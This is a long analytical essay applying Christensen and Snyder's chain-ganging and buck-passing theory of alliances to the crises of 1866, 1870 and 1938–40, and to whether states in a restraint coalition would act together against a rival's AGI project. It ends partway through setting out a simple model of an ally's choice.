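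In early 1938 Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, wrote that this policy rested on two assumptions he was sure would prove false: that France could hold its frontiers without a British army, and that the war would be long, so Britain should save its money for the later stages. According to the theory, these are almost exactly the beliefs that should lead to buck-passing.

The two allies also tried to shift the burden of defence onto each other. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along its German border. It left the route through Belgium open partly because French leaders thought a completed line would encourage Britain to stay at home. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the British war minister, argued by the same logic that if Britain announced irrevocably that it would never send an army, France would give up on British troops and extend the line to the sea.

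Most British officials disagreed with him. They wanted French troops to fight in Belgium and the Netherlands, so that Germany could not use those countries as bases for bombing Britain. After the loss of Czechoslovakia, the chiefs of staff also worried that France might "give up the unequal struggle" without a promise of British help. Britain therefore offered more in 1939 than in 1938, but it aimed to send only enough to keep the French fighting.

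Christensen and Snyder count only four British divisions in France by May 1940, which is too low; the National Army Museum counts ten. The arrival dates in British Military History's *France Norway 1940* suggest that four is about right for October 1939. Another regular division landed in December, and five Territorial divisions followed before the German attack. Ten divisions were few compared with France's 110 or so, so Christensen and Snyder's argument still holds, but France got more from its efforts to involve Britain than their figure implies.

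Neville Chamberlain, Britain's prime minister, gave way at Munich partly because he greatly overestimated what German bombers could do. Afterwards he moved spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he thought a German air attack on Britain would probably fail. Christensen and Snyder say this made him less afraid of the immediate casualties that a guarantee to Poland might bring. So growing confidence in defense made Britain bolder, the opposite of what their two-by-two figure would suggest.

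The figure treats the offense-defense balance as one thing, but a state's confidence in its ally's defenses and its confidence in its own had different effects here. A state is tempted to leave the fighting to an ally whose defenses it trusts, but it risks less by helping if it also trusts its own. Similarly, a member of a restraint coalition that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to act against an AGI project, even if it thought the other members could manage without its help.

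### Why France fought in 1939 and not in 1938

France had a much better opportunity in 1938 than in 1939. To get through Czechoslovakia's fortifications and 34 good divisions, Hitler would have needed most of his army and air force. That would have left France with an advantage of about seven to one in the west. The Westwall, Germany's line of bunkers facing France, was only 5 percent complete, and some of its concrete had not set. France let Czechoslovakia go anyway, and a year later it went to war for Poland on far worse terms. Christensen and Snyder give these figures:

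| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions available in the west | 8 | 35, of which 7 were first-line |
| Bunkers in the Westwall | 517 | 11,283 |
| British position | No help in a war for Czechoslovakia | Guarantee to Poland and a larger army |

(The numbers vary somewhat between accounts. Savic and Shirkey have ten German divisions facing 56 French ones in 1938, and about 1,000 finished bunkers. The advantage is then between five and six to one, which is still very large.)

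The last row of the table gives Christensen and Snyder's solution to the puzzle. French leaders thought they would lose a long war against Germany alone but would win a defensive war alongside a fully mobilized Britain. By 1939 they could expect a substantial British force about six months after the fighting began. Poland's resistance and then the winter would protect France until that force arrived. Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, expected Poland to be destroyed whatever France did, but he correctly thought its destruction would give France six months.

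On this view, the guarantee to Poland was itself a kind of buck-passing. France accepted a war in order to shift part of the burden to Britain, and it relied on strong defenses to survive until Britain was ready. This is plausible, but the explanation depends mainly on the prospect of British help. Any French government that thought Germany was too strong for France to fight alone would have waited for Britain, whether or not it believed that military technology favored the defender.

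French leaders thought Germany was too strong. In 1938, their military credited Germany with 116 available divisions and 2,760 front-line aircraft, when according to Savic and Shirkey it had 72 and 1,669. General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the air force, warned that a war would wipe out his planes in fifteen days. So although France had a seven-to-one advantage on paper, its government probably never believed it had an advantage.

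### Were the beliefs excuses?

The most damaging evidence against the theory is that Gamelin gave French and British leaders conflicting assessments. During the Munich crisis he warned French politicians that an attack on the Westwall would be "a modernized Somme", referring to the 1916 battle in which huge numbers of men died for a few miles of ground. That same September he told Chamberlain that a joint French and British offensive would surely succeed, because the German fortifications were unfinished and Germany was short of trained reservists and raw materials. Alexander Cadogan, a British official who was present, suspected that the French wanted to make a token attack to bring Britain into the war and then retreat behind the Maginot Line.

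Gamelin was also inconsistent about fortifications. He described the half-built Westwall as very hard to break but predicted that the Germans would easily get through the much more elaborate Czechoslovak defenses. French leaders also emphasized the power of the offensive when it suited them, as when they pointed out how easily Germany could bomb Paris if France acted without Britain. These estimates are hard to reconcile with a single belief about attack and defense, and they seem to have followed from French policy.

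Something similar happened in Britain. Basil Liddell Hart, an influential military writer, argued that defenders had the advantage even in tank warfare, so France could hold Germany without a large British army. Christensen and Snyder accept his critics' finding that he decided on limited liability first and worked out the military argument afterwards.

They concede that France's selective estimates strongly imply that the desire to pass the buck came before the estimates. But they maintain that governments did calculate strategically, "if only to sell a policy as plausible", and that policy generally followed the logic of the arguments. They also think that beneath the manipulation was a real belief that France and Britain together could stop Germany as they had in 1914–18.

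The match between argument and policy is only weak evidence for the theory, because a government that invented its arguments to suit its policy would show the same match as one that believed in the strength of the defense. The theory makes the stronger claim that governments held this belief, and one way to check it is to look at what leaders said when they had nobody to persuade. Chamberlain wrote to family members that the French defenses were so strong that Hitler might not attack them at all. Stalin's outburst in 1940 is evidence of the same kind. Neither man seems to have been making excuses. There is no comparable evidence for Gamelin, so the theory does reasonably well for Britain and the Soviet Union and rather badly for France.

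Shared beliefs about warfare may still limit which excuses are believable, even where they don't cause the policy. Gamelin could frighten politicians with the Somme because they remembered it. In 1912, when French officers expected the first battles to be decisive, a general who wanted to stay out of a war would have needed a different argument. Officials would have more room to say what suited them about an AGI project, because very few people could check a claim that sabotage was hopeless, and there is no common memory like the Somme to test it against.

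### An ally that nobody thought they could save

Another problem is that neither Britain nor France expected Czechoslovakia to hold. In Savic and Shirkey's account, the British chiefs of staff concluded that nothing Britain and its possible allies did could prevent Germany from overrunning Bohemia, the western part of the country. Gamelin expected Czechoslovakia to last a few days or weeks, because the annexation of Austria had opened its southern frontier. Britain and France gave up on Czechoslovakia because they expected a quick conquest, whereas in 1914 a similar fear about France had made Russia rush to help.

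The condition *p* × *L* > *c* from the discussion of 1914 shows why, because it assumed that early help would save the ally. To drop that assumption, let *r* be the amount by which early help *reduces* the probability that the ally falls. Committing early is then worthwhile when

*r* × *L* > *c*.

Russian planners in 1914 thought *r* was fairly large, since an invasion of East Prussia would draw German troops away from France. British and French leaders in 1938 thought Czechoslovakia was very likely to fall but that *r* was close to zero. They also thought *L* was fairly low, because they did not see Czechoslovakia as a very valuable ally. If Christensen and Snyder's figures for the western front are right, these leaders were probably wrong about *r*, but believing that help is useless discourages commitment even when the belief is wrong.

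So fear of a sudden defeat can lead to buck-passing as well as chain-ganging, depending on whether leaders think they can prevent it. Christensen and Snyder say that the help has to be effective, but their figure leaves this condition out. The condition would matter a great deal for AGI. A government might be terrified of a rival's project and still refuse to join an attack that it expected to delay the project by only a few weeks.

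### Ideology, fear of losses and the politics of arming

Christensen and Snyder argue against the simpler explanation that the western democracies and the Soviet Union distrusted each other too much to cooperate. They point out that republican France had managed a close alliance with the Russian tsar, an unlikely partner. They also reject the idea that the new states between Germany and the Soviet Union made an alliance impractical. Stalin stood aside even after the partition of Poland in September 1939 gave the Soviet Union a border with Germany.

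This reply works well for Stalin in 1940 but less well for 1938, when the states in between had a say. Savic and Shirkey write that Poland mobilized its army specifically to stop Soviet troops from crossing its territory, because it feared they would keep land that Poland had taken after the First World War. France could probably have tolerated Soviet help, but Poland would not let the troops through.

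Fear of repeating the slaughter of 1914–18 probably doesn't fully explain why governments wanted others to do the fighting. Christensen and Snyder point out that bloodshed didn't trouble Stalin, who passed the buck anyway. And if France had cared only about casualties, it should have refused to guarantee Poland and hoped that Hitler would go east, where French analysts thought his main ambitions lay. By guaranteeing Poland, France made itself the likely next target.

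That refutes the claim that France wanted to avoid losses whatever the strategic consequences, but not the more moderate claim that France wanted to win with as few French losses as possible and that British help finally made this look feasible. The moderate claim is hard to separate from Christensen and Snyder's own account, since they agree that war looked so damaging partly because leaders expected a war of attrition. They also mention that leaders may have avoided tight alliances because they blamed such alliances for 1914. They found little evidence for this but say they didn't look very hard.

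James Morrow argues in *Arms versus allies* (1993) that a state can make itself safer by arming or by finding allies, but that either will provoke opposition at home. Arming takes resources from the rest of the economy, while an alliance means giving up interests that conflict with the ally's. Governments weigh this opposition against the security each option would add. A state that seems to be leaving the fighting to others may therefore have chosen to build up its own forces instead of making concessions to a partner.

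Morrow's main case is the rise of Prussia in the 1860s, but he applies the argument to both world wars, and French spending gives it some support. He cites French defense spending of £215 million in 1938 and £750 million in 1939, or 8.2 and 22.8 percent of national income. (The 1939 figure may include money spent after the war began.) In 1938 the French general staff would not tell politicians that it was ready to fight, but in 1939 it would. France may have fought in 1939 because it had finally armed.

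However, Germany had armed too, and the number of its divisions and bunkers in the west had grown enormously. Morrow himself thinks politics almost certainly influenced the staff's assessments. French rearmament and the promise of British help also came at about the same time, so the French decision alone can't show which mattered more. The two theories are easier to tell apart in Stalin's case. In Morrow's reading, Stalin needed to rebuild his economy and army before he could face Germany alone, and would have accepted a war in which the western allies did at least their share of the fighting. This explains why he waited, but not why the fall of France surprised him.

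### Passing the problem to the future

Savic and Shirkey question whether Britain and France were passing the buck to each other. They argue that both governments mostly recognized the German threat and put off confronting it. Both had begun to rearm in earnest and hoped to be stronger in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938. The French cabinet thought it needed at least eighteen months to close the gap in air power, and Chamberlain feared that rearming too fast would exhaust British finances before the war came.

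They support this with a game in which several states each have a limited number of periods to decide whether to act against a challenger, and cannot take the decision back. Let *N* be the number of states that might act, *n* the number that do, and *x* what each can contribute. Let *β* be the challenger's existing power and *γ* what it would gain from its latest move. If the challenger is definitely aggressive, the smallest coalition that can offset it satisfies

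(*n* / *N*) × *x* = *β* + *γ*.

Suppose there are four states and *x* is 0.8. Two of them are enough if *β* + *γ* is 0.4, but three are needed if it is 0.6. A government that knows the challenger's strength but not its intentions can help form a coalition of the right size, then wait to see what the challenger does. If the government doesn't know the challenger's strength, it can't tell whether two states are enough. It may gamble that others will be enough, or conclude that no coalition would work and give up.

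For this reason, Savic and Shirkey think that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities does more harm than uncertainty about its intentions. Some evidence from 1938 supports this. British planners estimated that Germany had 89 divisions for the front and the allies about 60, and counted only 30 to 40 French divisions as available in the field. When comparing air forces, Britain and France each tended to count only its own planes against Germany's, leaving out its partner's and Czechoslovakia's 520. Poland told France that it would fight if France did, but its foreign minister doubted that France would and planned to use the crisis to take territory from Czechoslovakia. This bandwagoning made an effective coalition even less likely.

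But Savic and Shirkey face the same objection as Christensen and Snyder, and they admit that the one-sided comparisons may have come from leaders looking for reasons to do nothing. Their claim that states prefer delay to buck-passing also depends mainly on how one interprets the 1930s, because their formal game assumes that acting early is better and they discuss the benefits of waiting only outside it.

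In the 1930s delay and buck-passing were hard to tell apart. Britain could wait partly because it expected to rely on the French army in the meantime. It also gained more from waiting than France did. In September 1938 the Royal Air Force had one squadron of Spitfires, its newest fighter, and by the summer of 1940 it had enough modern fighters to hold off the German air force. Over the same period France lost the support of 34 divisions in the east, and Germany built the Westwall fortifications on its side of the French border.

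## The wars of 1866 and 1870, and whether the theory can be tested

Christensen and Snyder devised their theory to explain why European allies chain-ganged in 1914 but passed the buck in 1939. We should expect it to fit those two cases, so a fair test needs other wars. Christensen (1997), in *Perceptions and alliances in Europe, 1865–1940*, applied the theory to the years when Prussia defeated Austria and then France, and united Germany. The theory already considered leaders' beliefs about attack and defense, and he added their beliefs about the relative strength of the states involved.

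In 1990 relative strength had no independent role in the theory. Christensen and Snyder rejected the idea that Britain and France passed the buck in the 1930s simply because they were weaker relative to Germany than in 1914. They argued that a weak state shelters behind its defenses only if it thinks defenses work, and that if it thinks attack works, it makes up for its weakness with a surprise attack.

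But leaders who believe that attack is easy must still judge which side will win. They will expect the frontline state to fall quickly if they think the aggressor is stronger, and to win quickly without their help if they think the frontline state is stronger. A government can therefore believe in quick victories and still decide to wait.

### France in 1866

In the spring of 1866, Prussia and Austria were heading toward war over who would dominate Germany. Prussia allied with Italy on April 8, and Austria mobilized on April 21. France bordered Prussia's western provinces and could have threatened it from behind, but Emperor Napoleon III preferred to stay neutral.

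Most observers thought Austria was more likely to win. Its soldiers had trained for years, while Prussia relied on conscripts who served short terms in an untried system. According to GHDI, an online archive of documents on German history, many people, including the British, thought Prussia's policy was reckless and would probably end in its defeat. One London newspaper said Austrian troops might occupy Berlin within a month, while others expected a long and ruinous war. Otto von Bismarck, who directed Prussian policy, encouraged other governments to underrate Prussia.

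Napoleon III counted on the superiority of the Austrian army. He expected Austria and Prussia to wear each other down, after which France could step in as arbiter, break the stalemate and ask for land along the Rhine in return. He even approved of Prussia's alliance with Italy, which made the sides more equal.

Wawro (2009), in *Causes of the Franco-Prussian War*, describes how quickly this plan failed. On July 3, three weeks into the fighting, a quarter of a million Prussian troops under the elder Moltke smashed the Austrian army at Königgrätz, in Bohemia. Napoleon was still preparing to send an envoy to Prussian headquarters to urge restraint. Prussia and Austria agreed a preliminary peace on July 26. Bismarck demanded no territory from the Habsburg Empire, but, as GHDI notes, he took land in northern Germany and made secret military alliances with the middle-sized German states, so Prussia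 came out of the war much stronger.

France had 23 days to act between the battle and the preliminary peace. *Franco-Prussian War 1870–1871* reports that senior French officers expected to intervene and that many seemed eager to. Napoleon thought France was not ready to risk war. When the Austrian ambassador urged him to station an army of observation on the frontier, he told the British ambassador that it would have no effect while Germany was so excited. He asked Bismarck for land on the Rhine but did not press the demand when Bismarck refused.

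The condition *r* × *L* > *c* helps to explain why those 23 days were of so little use. Early help cannot reduce an ally's chance of defeat by more than that chance, so *r* can be no larger than *p*. Before Königgrätz, Napoleon thought Austria was unlikely to lose, which made *r* small. He learned from the battle that Austria needed help, but by then *r* was small again because Austria had already lost its main battle. Earlier French help might have changed the result, but only a government that had doubted Austria from the start would have prepared to give it.

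A state can wait safely only if the war lasts longer than it takes to see who is losing, mobilize and arrive. Three weeks was not long enough in 1866, and a contest over AGI might leave even less time.

It is less clear whether Napoleon was passing the buck. If he thought Austria was the stronger power, he had little reason to see Prussia as the threat. He was also partly hoping to profit from someone else's war. His view of their relative strength affected both whether Austria seemed to need help and which power seemed to need stopping. The war is therefore a more doubtful example of the theory, though it illustrates the danger of waiting very well.

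### Austria in 1870

Four years later, France fought Prussia while Austria, now Austria-Hungary, could wait. Stephen Walt writes in *The Origins of Alliances* that France went to war in 1870 confident that Austria-Hungary would soon join it against Prussia. Austria-Hungary stayed neutral. About six weeks after France declared war, the Germans captured Napoleon III and one of his armies at Sedan, and they had trapped another at Metz. The French fought on into 1871, but by September 1870 Austria-Hungary could have helped France only by joining the losing side.

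Austria may have repeated Napoleon's mistake by expecting France to hold out, but its neutrality doesn't prove that it did. Austria would also have stayed neutral if it had feared a Russian attack, or if its leaders no longer wanted to fight over Germany. Morrow offers another explanation in *Arms versus allies*, arguing that Austria and France failed to form an alliance in the 1860s because arming separately was politically easier for each of them.

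Morrow presents this as a failure of Christensen and Snyder's theory. He treats offensive war plans as evidence that leaders believed attack had the advantage. The official French plans were offensive, although some French engineers drew up plans that relied on fortifications. According to the theory, two states that believed attack had the advantage and faced a common threat should have bound themselves together, but France and Austria did not.

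Adding relative strength to the theory can explain at least the 1866 case. Someone who expected to see Austrian troops in Berlin within a month believed that attack could succeed quickly, but saw no need to rescue Austria. The 1997 version of the theory can account for that combination of beliefs, while the 1990 version can't. A skeptic could reply that anyone can save a theory by adding a variable whenever it fails.

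### Is the theory progressing or only being repaired?

Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, made this complaint about much of the work inspired by Waltz. He took his standard from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who thought that no experimental result can refute a theory, because its defenders can always add a proposition that explains the result away. Lakatos therefore judged a series of theories instead of a single one. A revision is progressive if it makes new and unexpected predictions and some of them turn out to be true, and degenerating if it only accommodates awkward evidence. Vasquez adds that the evidence that prompted a revision cannot also test it, because the result is already known.

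Waltz had said that balance-of-power politics prevail wherever there is anarchy and states want to survive. Both conditions held in the 1930s, but the powers failed to balance. Vasquez thinks this should count as evidence against Waltz, and that Christensen and Snyder explained it away by calling it buck-passing. Other realists also modified Waltz's claim. *The Origins of Alliance* argued that states balance against threats rather than simply against power, and Randall Schweller argued that states more often bandwagon, joining the stronger side in the hope of gain. With all these versions available, almost any response to a threat will confirm one of them. Vasquez compares this to the bet "Heads, I win; tails, you lose."

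He also doubts that anyone can reliably identify buck-passing. Britain, France and the Soviet Union might have been passing the buck in the late 1930s, or they might just have been slow to balance. He finds it more plausible that Britain and France were pursuing appeasement because of what they had learned from the First World War. And he thinks Britain was much more hesitant in 1914, when the cabinet was split until Germany violated Belgian neutrality, than in 1939, when British opinion had moved toward war after Hitler took Prague. On the theory's account of the two periods, it should have been the other way around. (Christensen and Snyder had called Britain an outlier in 1914.)

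The journal printed replies in the same issue. Christensen and Snyder (1997) claimed in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances* that their argument met Lakatos's standard. They said that it explained more than Waltz's theory and did so economically, that it had worked in new domains, and that its new assumptions did not contradict the core of the original. Walt (1997) objected in *The Progressive Power of Realism* that Vasquez had mistaken disagreement among realists for degeneration.

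Vasquez is persuasive that realism, as a family of theories, can't be proved wrong if its defenders accept whichever version fits the latest case. But Christensen and Snyder's own theory makes a definite prediction: when there are several great powers and their leaders expect quick conquests, they will not leave a vital ally to fight alone. Without such a prediction, Morrow could not have argued that the theory failed in the 1860s.

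Vasquez concedes in a footnote that the theory is falsifiable in principle, but he objects that Jack Levy, who studied the question in 1984, could not tell whether attack or defense had the advantage in particular historical periods. Christensen and Snyder therefore rely on what leaders perceived, which in Vasquez's view moves them away from realism and toward psychology. This objection matters much more for deciding whether realism deserves the credit than for predicting what allies will do.

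The claim about new domains is harder to assess. If Christensen added relative strength to the theory to explain the war of 1866, then by Vasquez's rule the addition has to be tested against a different war.

The additions also make the theory lopsided. It now allows leaders to stand aside because they think that defense is strong, that their ally is stronger than its opponent, or that their help would be useless. A historian can nearly always find a leader who believed one of these things. Chain-ganging requires leaders to believe none of them. The theory's explanation of why a state rushed in, as Russia did in 1914, is therefore easier to disprove than its explanation of why a state stayed out.

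### Measuring beliefs before the choice

Historians can test the theory by establishing what leaders believed before they chose, using evidence other than the choice itself. If they instead infer from Austria's neutrality in 1870 that it expected a long war, the theory will fit whatever Austria did.

Morrow's use of war plans in *Arms versus allies* is a sensible start. He points out that many measures of the offense-defense balance are based on which offensives succeeded, which leaders could not have known in advance. War plans are written beforehand, but they mainly show whether a state thinks it can attack, and the theory depends more on whether that state thinks its ally will collapse. Morrow also agrees with Jonathan Shimshoni that the same technology affects different states differently, and can affect one state differently under two war plans. If so, researchers should measure beliefs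 state by state and ally by ally rather than assign a single balance to a whole period.

Better evidence would be a general staff's estimate of how long a particular ally could hold out, written before the government had a policy to defend. Gamelin's contradictory advice in 1938 shows why the timing matters. The evidence for 1866 only partly meets this standard. The newspaper forecasts date from before the battle, but they were British and show little about what the French government thought. One source for Napoleon's confidence in Austria is a memoir published in 1906, forty years after the outcome was known.

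Researchers also need to fix the period of study in advance. Morrow observes that Christensen and Snyder never state which periods they cover, though they discuss 1911–1914 and 1938–1940. A study that began in 1909 would have to include France's refusal to back Russia that year and then show that beliefs had changed by 1912.

The theory would be wrong about a government that stood aside even though it believed that an ally it could not do without would fall quickly, thought prompt help would save that ally, and had the means to help. Finding such a case would count heavily against the theory, however many beliefs the theory includes.

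### The quiet 1880s

The 1880s are an awkward case for Christensen and Snyder. According to their figure, a Europe with several great powers should have seen either chain-ganging or buck-passing, but it avoided both. No ally dragged the others into a general war, and no aggressor conquered its neighbors one by one while the other powers looked on.

One possible reason is that governments shared a belief in defense at the end of the decade, as Christensen and Snyder describe, when each of Germany's opponents looked too strong to attack. These governments may have been willing to leave one another to fight alone, but that willingness did no harm because nobody attacked.

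Another possible reason is that Germany did not want more territory. According to 1914-1918-online, after a crisis in the mid-1870s Bismarck chose to protect what Germany had by isolating France and engaging the other powers, especially Austria-Hungary and Russia. Christensen and Snyder treat "Germany's aggressive aims" as a constant when they compare the two world wars. Germany lacked those aims in the 1880s, so there was no aggressor for states to leave to their allies, and the decade may not test the theory at all.

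The two reasons are hard to separate, since Germany may have been content partly because conquest looked difficult. The elder Moltke's plans suggest that beliefs about war had changed. He had won Prussia's last two wars, the first in a matter of weeks, yet he planned to stand on the defensive against France. Christensen and Snyder propose that such beliefs come from the last major war and from weak civilian control of the military. Moltke may have been thinking of the months of fighting after Sedan. If so, knowing which war a general remembers is not enough to predict what he will expect from the next one.

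## What offense dominance would mean for AGI projects

For an ally in 1914, "attack is easy" meant that the enemy might break its partner's army within weeks. For AGI, it could mean either that a state that completed AGI might be able to overpower everyone else, or that other states might easily wreck an AGI project before it was complete, because it needs large data centers that are hard to hide. A government has reason to fear standing aside if it expects AGI to be overpowering, but has reason to leave sabotage to another state if it expects sabotage to be easy. Many governments could believe both, and Christensen and Snyder's figure has only one category for a perceived offensive advantage, so we can't use it to predict what they would do.

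### Four beliefs that went together in 1914

The Russian planners who came to fear for France after 1911 believed that a French defeat would be a disaster for Russia, that Russia could not repair it later, that a quick Russian invasion would improve France's chances of survival, and that Russia could withstand the consequences of attacking early. Faith in quick offensives supported most of these beliefs, since an enemy that can win in weeks is dangerous, leaves no time for a second try, and is hard for one country to hold off.

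With AGI, a government could hold any of these beliefs without the others. By definition, a rival's decisive advantage would make losing very bad and impossible for anyone to repair later. But the definition doesn't determine how hard the project is to stop beforehand, whether one state could stop it alone, or what the rival would do to states that tried.

Two ministers could agree that a rival's AGI would end their countries' independence and still disagree about what to do. A minister who thinks a partner's cyberattack will almost certainly work can stay out of it, while one who thinks it will fail unless his country opens its networks and bases to the attackers has a strong reason to join. Polling governments only on whether AGI would be decisive would miss this disagreement.

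### Would AGI be decisive?

The usual argument that AGI would give a decisive advantage starts from AI that does AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a small lead could grow once one side has automated its research, because each generation of systems helps to build the next one faster. The leader could then use its systems to interfere with rivals' projects and build an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects that armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors, who compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

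Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions that would have to hold for AGI to give one state a decisive advantage. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, because if it rose gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects or interfere in time. The new capability would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a rival that could still destroy the leader's cities would not be at its mercy. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions to see what follows, and don't argue that either will hold.

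James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI would let a state escape nuclear retaliation. He writes with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the research organization RAND and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania. The state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defense. The first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys or choose its movements at random, and no amount of intelligence could predict those movements without the relevant information.

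Fearon argues that a perfect missile shield would not be enough either, since a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. He points out that North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States and China, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If economic size gives so little leverage over North Korea, explosive growth from AGI might give little leverage over any well-armed nuclear state. He says conflicts between nuclear powers resemble auctions more than wrestling matches, because the weaker side can raise the risk of nuclear war if it cares more about the outcome.

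This is a strong argument that nuclear powers would be safe from conquest, but it applies less well to other states. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and some of them depend on an ally's promise to use its own. Such a state could lose its independence to an AGI-armed rival even if the United States, Russia and China all remained safe. Members of a restraint coalition might therefore agree about the technology but differ greatly in how much they would lose.

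(Fearon guesses that AGI would favor the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and AGI would improve targeting. If he is right, AGI could make the offense-defense balance more defensive in the ordinary military sense while governments were panicking about a rival's lead.)

Other objections concern the speed of the jump. *Against racing to AGI* points out that military strength depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that robotics has advanced too slowly for anyone to count on AI to manufacture them quickly. It also notes that present cybersecurity can't prevent a state from stealing a rival's models. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at about the same time. They add that a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large the lead was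 or how long it would last, and so would be more reluctant to gamble on using it.

Delaney argues that superintelligence has no threshold that gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a week early. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, and if Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China probably won't be disempowered. This matters for alliances because a gap offers no obvious moment to act. In 1914 governments could see an army mobilize, but members of a restraint coalition would each have to decide when a growing gap had become intolerable, and might do so months apart.

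Delaney also distinguishes between a decisive advantage, with which a state would almost certainly get its way against any opponent, and an overwhelming one, with which it could do so while losing almost nothing. A United States with only a decisive advantage might leave China alone, because a confrontation could still endanger some American cities or divert resources from rapid growth at home. But China would probably not find it very comforting to depend on American restraint. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China will expect unmatched American superintelligence to leave it almost totally disempowered.

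Nuclear weapons also could not deter the harm that might follow if a rival built a superintelligence and lost control of it. The system might threaten every country, including the one that built it. Fearon takes no position on this danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat it as a public cost, which falls on both the developer and its rival, and allow it to be larger than anything a state could gain by winning. So a government could accept Fearon's whole argument about submarines and missiles and still consider the rival's project intolerable.

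On balance, the evidence that AGI would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power is weak, mainly because such an advantage would require a very fast jump in capability and a way to disarm an enemy that has had decades to prepare. But nobody can rule it out, and it is easier to imagine against smaller states. Leaders might also act on a mistaken belief that AGI would give this advantage. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, RAND researchers found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect "explosive growth and decisive military advantages" from AGI, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the leading country to stay ahead.

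In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. The related *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A restraint coalition would be trying to prevent a monopoly, so an attack by its members would be the less likely kind.

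### Why the belief makes racing self-defeating

Advocates of racing argue that if superintelligence will be decisive, the United States must get it before China. Katzke and Futerman accept that it will be decisive but reject this conclusion. If Chinese leaders also think superintelligence will be decisive, they have reason to attack the American project before it succeeds, because they could not resist afterwards. They might consider a limited cyber or conventional attack less dangerous than permanent subordination.

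Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this and find all of them implausible. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no rival project to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but its rivals could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because the American lead disappears if rivals can steal the project's results, and they have more reason to use force if they can't.

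Winning would also be dangerous, because a decisive lead is most likely if AI improves extremely fast, which would give its developers the least time to learn how to control it. Whoever controlled a system strong enough to overpower foreign armies could also use it at home. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project might destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma with the structure of Jervis's Stag Hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap these last two payoffs, but only this order matches their description.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above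 1/9. This supports their claim that inspections could allow cooperation even if they were far from perfect.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, though, which Katzke and Futerman invented for illustration. If racing alone had a payoff of 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident in its rival. Roussel and colleagues find that the game states are playing depends on their circumstances. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly equal and the winner takes everything, both race unless they consider the catastrophe extremely bad. If they consider it somewhat worse than that, they face a trust dilemma. In other conditions the leader prefers to pause but the laggard prefers to race and overtake it, so no amount of trust would help.

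Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. That depends on governments believing in those dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war but also less likely to worry about losing control.

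Katzke and Futerman think a treaty might need little enforcement, because leaders who understood the danger of a conflict would be deterred by it. This argument works best with two powers, since neither can hope that somebody else will attack the other's project. It is weaker for a restraint coalition, because a government tempted to build AGI will fear an attack only if it expects somebody to carry one out. If five states all want the project stopped, but each expects another to take the risk, the threat isn't very credible.

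### Could one state stop the project alone?

There is less evidence on this than on decisiveness, and specialists disagree. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that computing power is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy, but that a determined state might continue in hardened underground sites or spread its training over many locations.

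These claims aren't quite contradictory. Wrecking a few large data centers might delay a project by some months, while ending it would require much more. Members of a coalition would need to agree on what counts as success before they could agree on whether they needed one another. Delaney's standard is a delay of at least six months. He thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected to be disempowered, would act against American projects and delay them by that long, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Combined with his 70 percent chance that China would hold that belief in the first place, the overall probability is about 25 percent. So even in his estimate, which is fairly favorable to the idea, a belief that AGI would be decisive often fails to produce effective action.

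### A model of the ally's choice

The four beliefs are easier to compare in a simple model. No published source contains this model, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. A partner has attacked a rival's AGI project, and an ally must decide whether to join. Let

- *L* be the ally's loss if the rival wins,
- *c* the cost to the ally of joining,
- *q*₁ the chance that the attack succeeds if the partner acts alone,
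- *q*₂ the chance that it succeeds with the ally's help,
- *w* the chance that somebody can repair a failure later, and
- *r* the chance that the rival wins for good if nobody attacks at all.

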